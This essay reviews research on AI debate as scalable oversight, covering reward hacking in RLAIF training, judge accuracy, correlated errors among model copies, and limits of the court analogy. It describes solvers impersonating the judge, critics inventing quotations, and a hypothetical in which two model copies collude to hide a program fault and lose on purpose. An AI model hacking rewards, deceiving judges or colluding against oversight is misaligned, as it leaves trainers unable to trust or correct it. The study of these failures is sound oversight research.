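The strongest evidence that opposition itself can help comes from a training experiment at Google DeepMind. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), one model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The first model may learn to get higher scores without giving better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

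Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the one-party version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the fraction of eight independent judgments that accepted it. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before it was judged, and the critic's reward was the fraction that rejected it. The solver and the critic had the same weights but different instructions, and both learned during training. Each could reason privately before writing, but neither had documents that the other lacked.

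Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising even after the solutions had started to get worse. By 30 per cent of the way into training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

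| How the model learned | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| From the judge alone | 72.6% |
| From the judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| From the correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between learning from the judge alone and learning from the correct answers. This is a gain of only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Someone training a model without the correct answers would not know when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop.

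The critic also started hacking the judge. In early tests without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every case because the judge favoured longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed during these tests. They think the critic had an advantage because it could adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver had to prepare for any attack.

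The researchers therefore penalised critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The limit kept training stable, but it may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. It applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Critics told to confirm correct solutions attacked solutions just as much as critics told to argue against them. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly accept this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They care more about whether the critic's attacks make the solver write correct solutions than about whether the critic tells the truth.

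Several other tests suggest that the benefit depended on the opponent also learning. In preliminary experiments, adding a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did not improve on the one-party version. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and asking for numbered steps lowered accuracy.

Letting the solver reply had no benefit in preliminary tests with the usual judge, but it helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic often invented quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply, the judge became more reliable and the solver ended up more accurate, nearly as accurate as with the usual judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals, but they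 did not train their models on the verdicts.

The critic was also slow to learn how to convince the judge, even though it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it separately on the correct answers. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from, and an opponent's correct objections help little if the judge cannot follow them.

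Other recent training results are less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, and the solver improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of several arguments, and found that critics improved accuracy but that optimising the critic against the solver added little.

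### Human and model judges before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues measured whether people and models correct false beliefs after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two statements in three speeches of about 100 words each. Neither copy had a source text or any other evidence that the other lacked.

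Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy. Only the increase was statistically significant.

Part of that increase may be due to the low starting point. If the debate had only confused the judges into answering at random, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3 to about 50 per cent. After the arguments, the groups' accuracy differed by about nine percentage points. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups of that size, such a difference could easily arise by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people change their minds after a debate than that debate leads to more accurate answers than consultancy.

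Some of the 507 participants took part in group versions of the experiment, and Carro and colleagues also combined individual answers into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards, and the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing. Combining answers from people who have all read the same debate brings in no new evidence, but it can cancel out some of their individual mistakes in following the arguments.

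The results for model judges were mixed. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers did not try to influence their beliefs beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
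| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so their accuracy had less room to improve than people's did. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, scored close to chance after the debate.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start with either a true or a false belief about the general topic, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50 per cent. Debate then raised it to 60.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9 per cent for GPT-4o, but had almost no effect for Claude Sonnet 4. When Claude started with the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. This may be partly because it kept following its instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would treat a belief of its own.

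The human judges' improvement need not conflict with the argument that a judge learns nothing from strictly opposed parties whose claims she cannot verify. That argument assumes that both parties use their best strategies and that the judge understands those strategies. Claude Opus 4.5 may have been worse at defending false statements than true ones, and the judges could check what it said against their own general knowledge. If the debater had been better at lying, the judges might not have improved.

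### Who held which evidence

The table compares the evidence available in all seven studies.

| Study | The two parties | Evidence only one party had | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Different people, or GPT-4 on both sides | None | Quotations from the story |
| Khan and colleagues | Copies of one model in the main comparison | None | Quotations from the story |
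| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | One model on both sides in the main experiments | None | Quotations in three tasks, everything in the others |
| Elasky and colleagues | One model as proposer and critic | None | The whole problem |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two different models | None | The whole question |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | One model as solver and critic | No documents, only private reasoning | The whole problem |
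| Carro and colleagues | Copies of one model | None | Both statements, but no source text |

These designs can show how a judge's accuracy changes with the number of parties, the rules of the exchange or the judge's own ability, but not with the correlation between the parties' evidence, because none of them gave one party a document that the other lacked. Jiang and colleagues used different models, which may make different mistakes, but they did not repeat the test with two copies of one model.

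A reading experiment could vary the correlation between the debaters' information. In one version, both debaters would read the whole story. In another, each would read a different half, with the same limits on speeches and quotations. If only the debater defending the wrong answer had read the decisive passage, that debater could keep quiet about it and the opponent could not quote it. The disclosure models therefore predict that judges would make more mistakes with the divided story, even though the two debaters together would have all of it. Block and colleagues made a similar comparison with human parties in their experiment on private and correlated information.

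## Where the comparison with a court fails for copies of one model

People who trust an adversarial court usually rely on several features of the parties. In a dispute over a house sale, the buyer and seller hold different documents, make mistakes independently, and want opposite outcomes. Each can send an investigator to the house, and each risks punishment for lying or destroying evidence. Two copies of one AI model start with few of these features, although a trainer can supply some of them.

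| What a court relies on | Copies of one model, by default | What a trainer can arrange |
|---|---|---|
| The parties hold different evidence | Fails | Different documents or databases for each copy |
| Their mistakes are separate | Largely fails | A little through different methods, more through a different model |
| They want opposite outcomes | Uncertain | Opposed rewards during training |
| Lying and withholding carry penalties | Fails | Lower rewards for whatever the trainer can detect |
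| Each party can investigate | Fails without tools | Holds once each copy has tools and time |

### Giving the copies different documents

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they learned the same things in training. They can still hold different private evidence if the trainer gives them different information, for example by showing one copy an inspector's report and the other a builder's invoices, or by letting only one of them search a database.

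Dividing the evidence between the copies makes them more like litigants, but it does not always help the judge, because a copy can hide evidence that its opponent lacks. A trainer who wants the judge to learn all the evidence therefore has a reason to give both copies the whole file, and to divide it only when it is too long for one copy to read.

She also has an advantage over a court, because she knows exactly which documents each copy received. If she gives the judge a list of them, the judge can check any claim by a copy that it never had the inspector's report. But nobody has a similar list of what a model learned in training.

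### Young's argument that identical debaters add nothing

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) argues that debate has no advantage when the two models know the same things. The paper treats every possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. The answers that one model can represent form a *subspace*, such as a flat plane within three-dimensional space. An arrow w of length 1 represents the scoring rule, and answers score higher the further they reach in its direction. The best score a model can achieve alone is the length of the shadow that w casts on that model's subspace. K is the higher of the two models' best scores.

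Young assumes that a debate can reach any answer in the two subspaces combined. The *private information value*, η, is the length of the part of w that the second system's subspace adds to the first one's. That part is at right angles to the first shadow, so by Pythagoras' theorem the best combined score is √(K² + η²). The advantage of debate over the better system alone is

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

The table gives this advantage when K is 0.6. Since w has length 1, η cannot then exceed 0.8.

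| Private information value, η | Advantage of debate, Δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 |

Identical systems have identical subspaces, so η and Δ are both zero. Debate then does no better than training a single model on AI feedback. Irving and colleagues pointed out that using the same weights for both debaters is an easy way to make them equally capable, but Young replies that it also removes debate's advantage.

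The formula follows from the assumptions, but some of the paper's descriptions of it go too far. The change from small to large values of η is smooth, though Young calls it a "phase transition" between values where debate is barely worthwhile and values where it is essential. Each small increase in η raises Δ by η/√(K² + η²) times as much, and this factor climbs steadily from 0 towards 1 without a jump. The advantage also stays bounded as the angle between the subspaces approaches 90 degrees, where Young states that it "grows without bound". The paper's formula for that case contains the tangent of half the angle, which is only 1 at 90 degrees, and no score can exceed 1 in any case.

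Another problem is that the paper's example of one-sided private knowledge, where only one debater knows the better answer, has useful private knowledge on both sides. The first system covers directions 1 and 2, the second covers directions 1 and 3, and the scoring rule values directions 2 and 3 equally. Each system scores 0.71 alone, and the two score 1 together. If only one system had useful private knowledge, it could achieve the combined score by itself, and Δ would be zero by the paper's definition. The second system could then matter only to a judge who did not know which system to believe, and the paper's model has no such judge.

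### Combining knowledge under pressure to win

Young gives a reason to doubt another assumption, that debate pools the debaters' knowledge. Two systems with complementary knowledge move one after the other, and each either contributes what it knows or argues only for its own position. Suppose the joint answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if neither does and 0.4 if only one does. Each system's payoff is this score, plus a bonus λ if it argues only for its own position.

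If λ is 0.2, the system that moves first gets 1 by contributing and 0.9 by holding back, so both systems contribute. If λ is 0.4, the first system gets 1.1 by holding back, so it doesn't contribute. The score then drops to 0.7, even though the second system would have contributed if the first had. In general, the two fail to combine their knowledge once λ exceeds the gain from combining it, which is 0.3 here.

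In an ordinary debate, the reward depends only on who wins, so the debaters have no direct stake in the quality of the joint answer. Debate is therefore on the wrong side of this threshold whenever a good answer requires contributions from both debaters.

Experiments with pairs of different models show a similar failure. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* tested whether models could find mistakes in GPT-4's answers. A judge that picked the right verdict whenever either model had it would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model alone. But when the models argued for opposite verdicts, the result was worse than the better model alone in most pairs. In four of the six, it was worse by 14 to 45 points on a measure that gives extra weight to finding mistakes. The debaters misread the requirements and made overconfident claims. A version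 that told them to supply missing evidence and concede good points did better, but one of the debating models also served as the judge, so the judge was not neutral.

### Identical opponents that did help

Young also assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly. Such a judge doesn't need anyone to check an argument, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons for having an opponent. In the example of the 1,024 loads, η is zero because both engineers have the same file, but an opponent who can find the false entry still removes the judge's errors.

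The paper accepts that real judges are imperfect but claims this doesn't matter when the models share their knowledge, because debate and single-model training then lead to the same result. Google DeepMind's training experiment contradicts this, because a critic with the same weights as the solver made training much more stable. Young's theorem describes the best answer a model could give, while the critic affected which answers training produced.

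Earlier training experiments help show where the benefit comes from. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael) compared four arrangements in which the judge could not see the story.

| What the judge received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Both sides' cases, weighed separately | 72% |
| Both sides' cases together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
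| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer produced most of the nine-point gain, and letting the debaters respond to each other added only two points. Either the debaters made few useful rebuttals or the judge did not benefit from them. This result is a weaker objection to Young than DeepMind's is, because a consultant assigned to a side is a worse source than a model that tries to give the best answer.

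Human judges are imperfect too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debates gave one side a biased presentation. Of the 188 judges who did not base their verdict on inconsistencies in the stories, 63 per cent chose that side. Only two of the eight who did chose it, but eight people are too few to establish that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge.

### When both copies make the same mistake

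A critic can point out a mistake only if it does not make the same mistake itself. Suppose each copy errs with probability e. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing networks of AI agents, uses a standard way to model correlated errors. With probability ρ the two results are identical, and otherwise they are independent. Both copies then err with probability

ρe + (1 − ρ)e² = e² + ρe(1 − e)

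The table uses an error rate of 10 per cent for each copy.

| Correlation, ρ | Both copies err | Share of one copy's mistakes that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In a debate, the second copy has to object to something even if it shares the first copy's mistake. It may then attack a correct step and leave the false one unchallenged, so the judge hears an objection but learns nothing about the mistake.

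Adding copies does little to solve this. With ρ at 0.5, three copies all err in 5.05 per cent of cases, only slightly less often than two copies do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for economies of AI agents, proves that increasing the size of a committee cannot by itself guarantee an error rate below ρe, which is 5 per cent here.

### How similar the mistakes are

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models to accept or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated a *latent* correlation, which treats each yes-or-no vote as the result of a hidden score falling above or below a cut-off. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority of three samples therefore barely reduced the losses from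 wrong decisions.

Latent correlations need to be converted before they go into the formula for ρ. If two models each err 10 per cent of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 means that both err in about 3.9 per cent of cases, which gives a ρ of 0.32. Li and Hai found average latent correlations of about 0.58 to 0.60 between open-weight models from different families. Replacing one of two copies with a different model can therefore remove a large share of the overlap in their errors.

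Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found a similar contrast on questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, and in terms of squared error the thirty were equivalent to about 1.1 independent copies. The copies' random errors were independent, but on each question the copies shared the model's usual mistake, which averaging cannot remove.

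| Study | Task | Same model or family | Different models or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |
| Li and Hai (latent correlation) | Accepting or rejecting claims and solutions | Median 1.00, mean 0.84 (same model) | About 0.59 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | Checking labels for products | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 |
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | – | 0.39 |
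| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasting | – | 0.77 |

The figures are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the tasks. But in each study that made the comparison, models' errors were more similar to those of their own copies or relatives than to those of other models. It is less clear whether family matters beyond that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but neither Li and Hai nor Fortuna and Bertalanič found a clear family effect.

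Even different models are far from independent. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families but were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, whereas a debate would at least present that model's reasons.

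Diversity may also be getting harder to find. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, the same as ρ in the formula for shared mistakes. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.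 They did not test debate.

These measurements are of limited use for debate because they mostly compare models doing the same task. A solver and a critic do different tasks, and it may be easier to recognise a mistake in a finished solution than to avoid making it. The best test of a critic would be how often it catches the solver's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors yet miss the ones its own generator tends to make. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports such a failure in programming. Groups of AI agents reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but reviewers that had already approved the code missed flaws that the generator then put back in.

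### Can a trainer make the mistakes more separate?

Asking copies to work in different ways sometimes makes them a little less likely to share errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Among pairs in which both specifications were wrong, 25.2 per cent were wrong in the same way when they used the same formal language, compared with 21.9 per cent when they used different languages. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10.1 and 5.7 per cent.

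Giving the copies different personalities has not worked as well. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran more than 5,500 discussions and control runs with 23 small models. Their agents answered separately, read each other's answers, revised their own and then voted. Personas such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles lowered accuracy, and three nearly identical personas did the most harm. Varying how randomly the copies chose their words made no measurable difference.

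Without personas, three copies did better than one on three of the four automatically scored tasks. Most of the gain came from having more attempts, as the table shows for two of the tasks.

| Task | One copy | Three copies, three rounds of discussion | Nine separate answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

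Ferreira and colleagues found gains from voting, while Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost none. A likely reason is that more of the mistakes on the questions Ferreira and colleagues used were random and so differed from one attempt to the next.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies discuss their estimates. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93 per cent, but the errors all the copies shared were as large as before. A judge who took the copies' agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have been badly misled. Letting each copy revise its own answer without seeing the others' improved the answers at least as much as discussion did.

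In both studies, the agents worked together to find the right answer, and none had to defend a side. The results therefore show how little copies may learn from each other, but not how much a judge may learn from opposed copies. A copy that agrees with a wrong answer in a discussion might still find the answer's weak point if it were rewarded for doing so.

Replacing one copy with a different model also has drawbacks. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, mixed teams overturned 64 per cent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43 per cent for copies, but the mixed teams' accuracy depended on how capable their members were rather than how different they were. Their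 discussions also stopped helping after the first exchange, which does not fit Young's prediction that models with different training need longer debates.

### A judge from the same family

Courts disqualify a judge who is related to one of the parties. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers written by other models. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Much of this difference was associated with how predictable the judge found the wording. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same bias in the judging of medical answers, where judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did.

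This favouritism should matter less in a debate between two copies, because the judge is equally related to both. It becomes a problem if a trainer replaces one copy with a model from another family and keeps a judge related to the remaining copy. The debaters would then be somewhat more independent of each other, but the judge would no longer be neutral.

In either case, if both debaters and the judge believe the same false step, nobody in the debate will question it. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice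 version of the test, 51 per cent to 41.

The order of the arguments can also decide a close case. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges named a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Copies write alike and argue equally well, so their judge may be especially likely to be swayed by order. The trainer can check for this by having the judge decide each case in both orders.

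### Do the copies really oppose each other?

Copies of one model have to be told to disagree, unlike a buyer and a seller, and the instruction may have only a superficial effect. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small committees of models discuss 50 political and social questions in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. In pairs of copies, 71.3 per cent of the replies under hostile instructions still leaned towards agreement, and 12.0 per cent leaned towards disagreement. Pairs from different families leaned towards disagreement in 43.7 per cent of replies. In all the committees, including those of copies, members kept their initial option more than 90 per cent of the time. The questions had no correct answer and nobody won or lost, so rewards might have produced stronger opposition.

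Copies assigned to opposite answers still have the same beliefs, so one of them must argue against what both believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were less aggressive when defending their own prior belief and cited more evidence when arguing against it. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the arguments that went against the model's belief. A judge may therefore learn what the copies believe rather than what is true. If their shared belief is wrong, even a judge who can tell which side is sincere will be misled.

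Copies may also share a goal despite having opposite assignments. Suppose they debate whether a program is safe to install, and both have evidence of a hidden fault that they aim to preserve. The copy assigned to "unsafe" can win by revealing the fault. If preserving the fault matters more to it than winning, it will raise a trivial complaint instead and probably lose. The judge then becomes more confident in the program because it survived what looked like a real attack.

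Two litigants who wanted to stage such a contest would normally have to agree to it and trust each other to keep the agreement. Copies of one model may not need to communicate, because each can predict the other by considering what it would do in the same position. The copy defending "safe" could stay silent about the fault and expect its opponent to do the same.

Opposed rewards do not guarantee that two copies of one model will compete. A copy that cares only about its own reward has a reason to try to win. But the total reward is the same whoever wins, so a copy that cares equally about both rewards has no reason to prefer winning. Even a slight aim in common with the other copy could then lead it to lose on purpose.

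Training can still create opposition between copies if it rewards each one separately for winning. Google DeepMind's critic, for example, learned to attack even correct solutions. But two copies have no obvious reason to protect the same wrong answer in competition mathematics. A trainer would learn more about collusion by planting a fault that both copies had a reason to hide and checking whether the opponent revealed it.

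### Penalties and investigations

A litigant who commits perjury can lose money or go to prison, whereas a copy that lies can only lose reward, and only if the trainer detects the lie. Suppose that a certain kind of lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that the trainer deducts the reward for five wins whenever she catches one. She then has to catch more than 4 per cent of these lies for lying to lower the debater's expected reward. Catching that many is easy for invented quotations but harder for misleading summaries, because recognising a misleading summary may require the understanding that the judge lacks.

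Incentives also act at different times. A witness can expect punishment for what he says today, but rewards stop changing a model's behaviour once training is over, so its honesty depends on habits it has already formed.

Investigation is easier to arrange than in a court. A trainer can let each copy search for documents, run programs or do calculations, and she can reward this work directly instead of relying on each copy's stake in the verdict to motivate it. However, copies with the same tools may search in the same places. If each misses a document 30 per cent of the time, both miss it in 9 per cent of cases when their searches are independent, but in about 28 per cent when ρ, the correlation between their misses, is 0.9. Assigning them different places to search should reduce the overlap, provided they must then exchange what they find.

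### What copies do better than litigants

In court, the better case may lose because the other side could afford a better lawyer. Copies of one model have the same ability, so the judge is less likely to reward skill instead of truth. In Emons and Fluet's model of costly exaggeration, the two parties' distortions cancel out only if lying is equally easy for both. The contest between copies can still be unequal, because a critic who sees a finished solution can adapt its attack to it. A trainer can respond by having the copies swap roles or by giving the weaker position an extra reply.

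A copy is also well placed to notice what its opponent leaves out. A seller's lawyer may not know that the buyer has a damaging letter. A copy that has read the same file knows the letter exists, and can probably guess which passage its opponent wants to avoid, because it would want to avoid the same one in its opponent's position. Copies are therefore most useful when one party hides or misstates something that both understand. When neither understands it, the trainer needs a different model, a tool that can check the answer, or a person who knows the subject.
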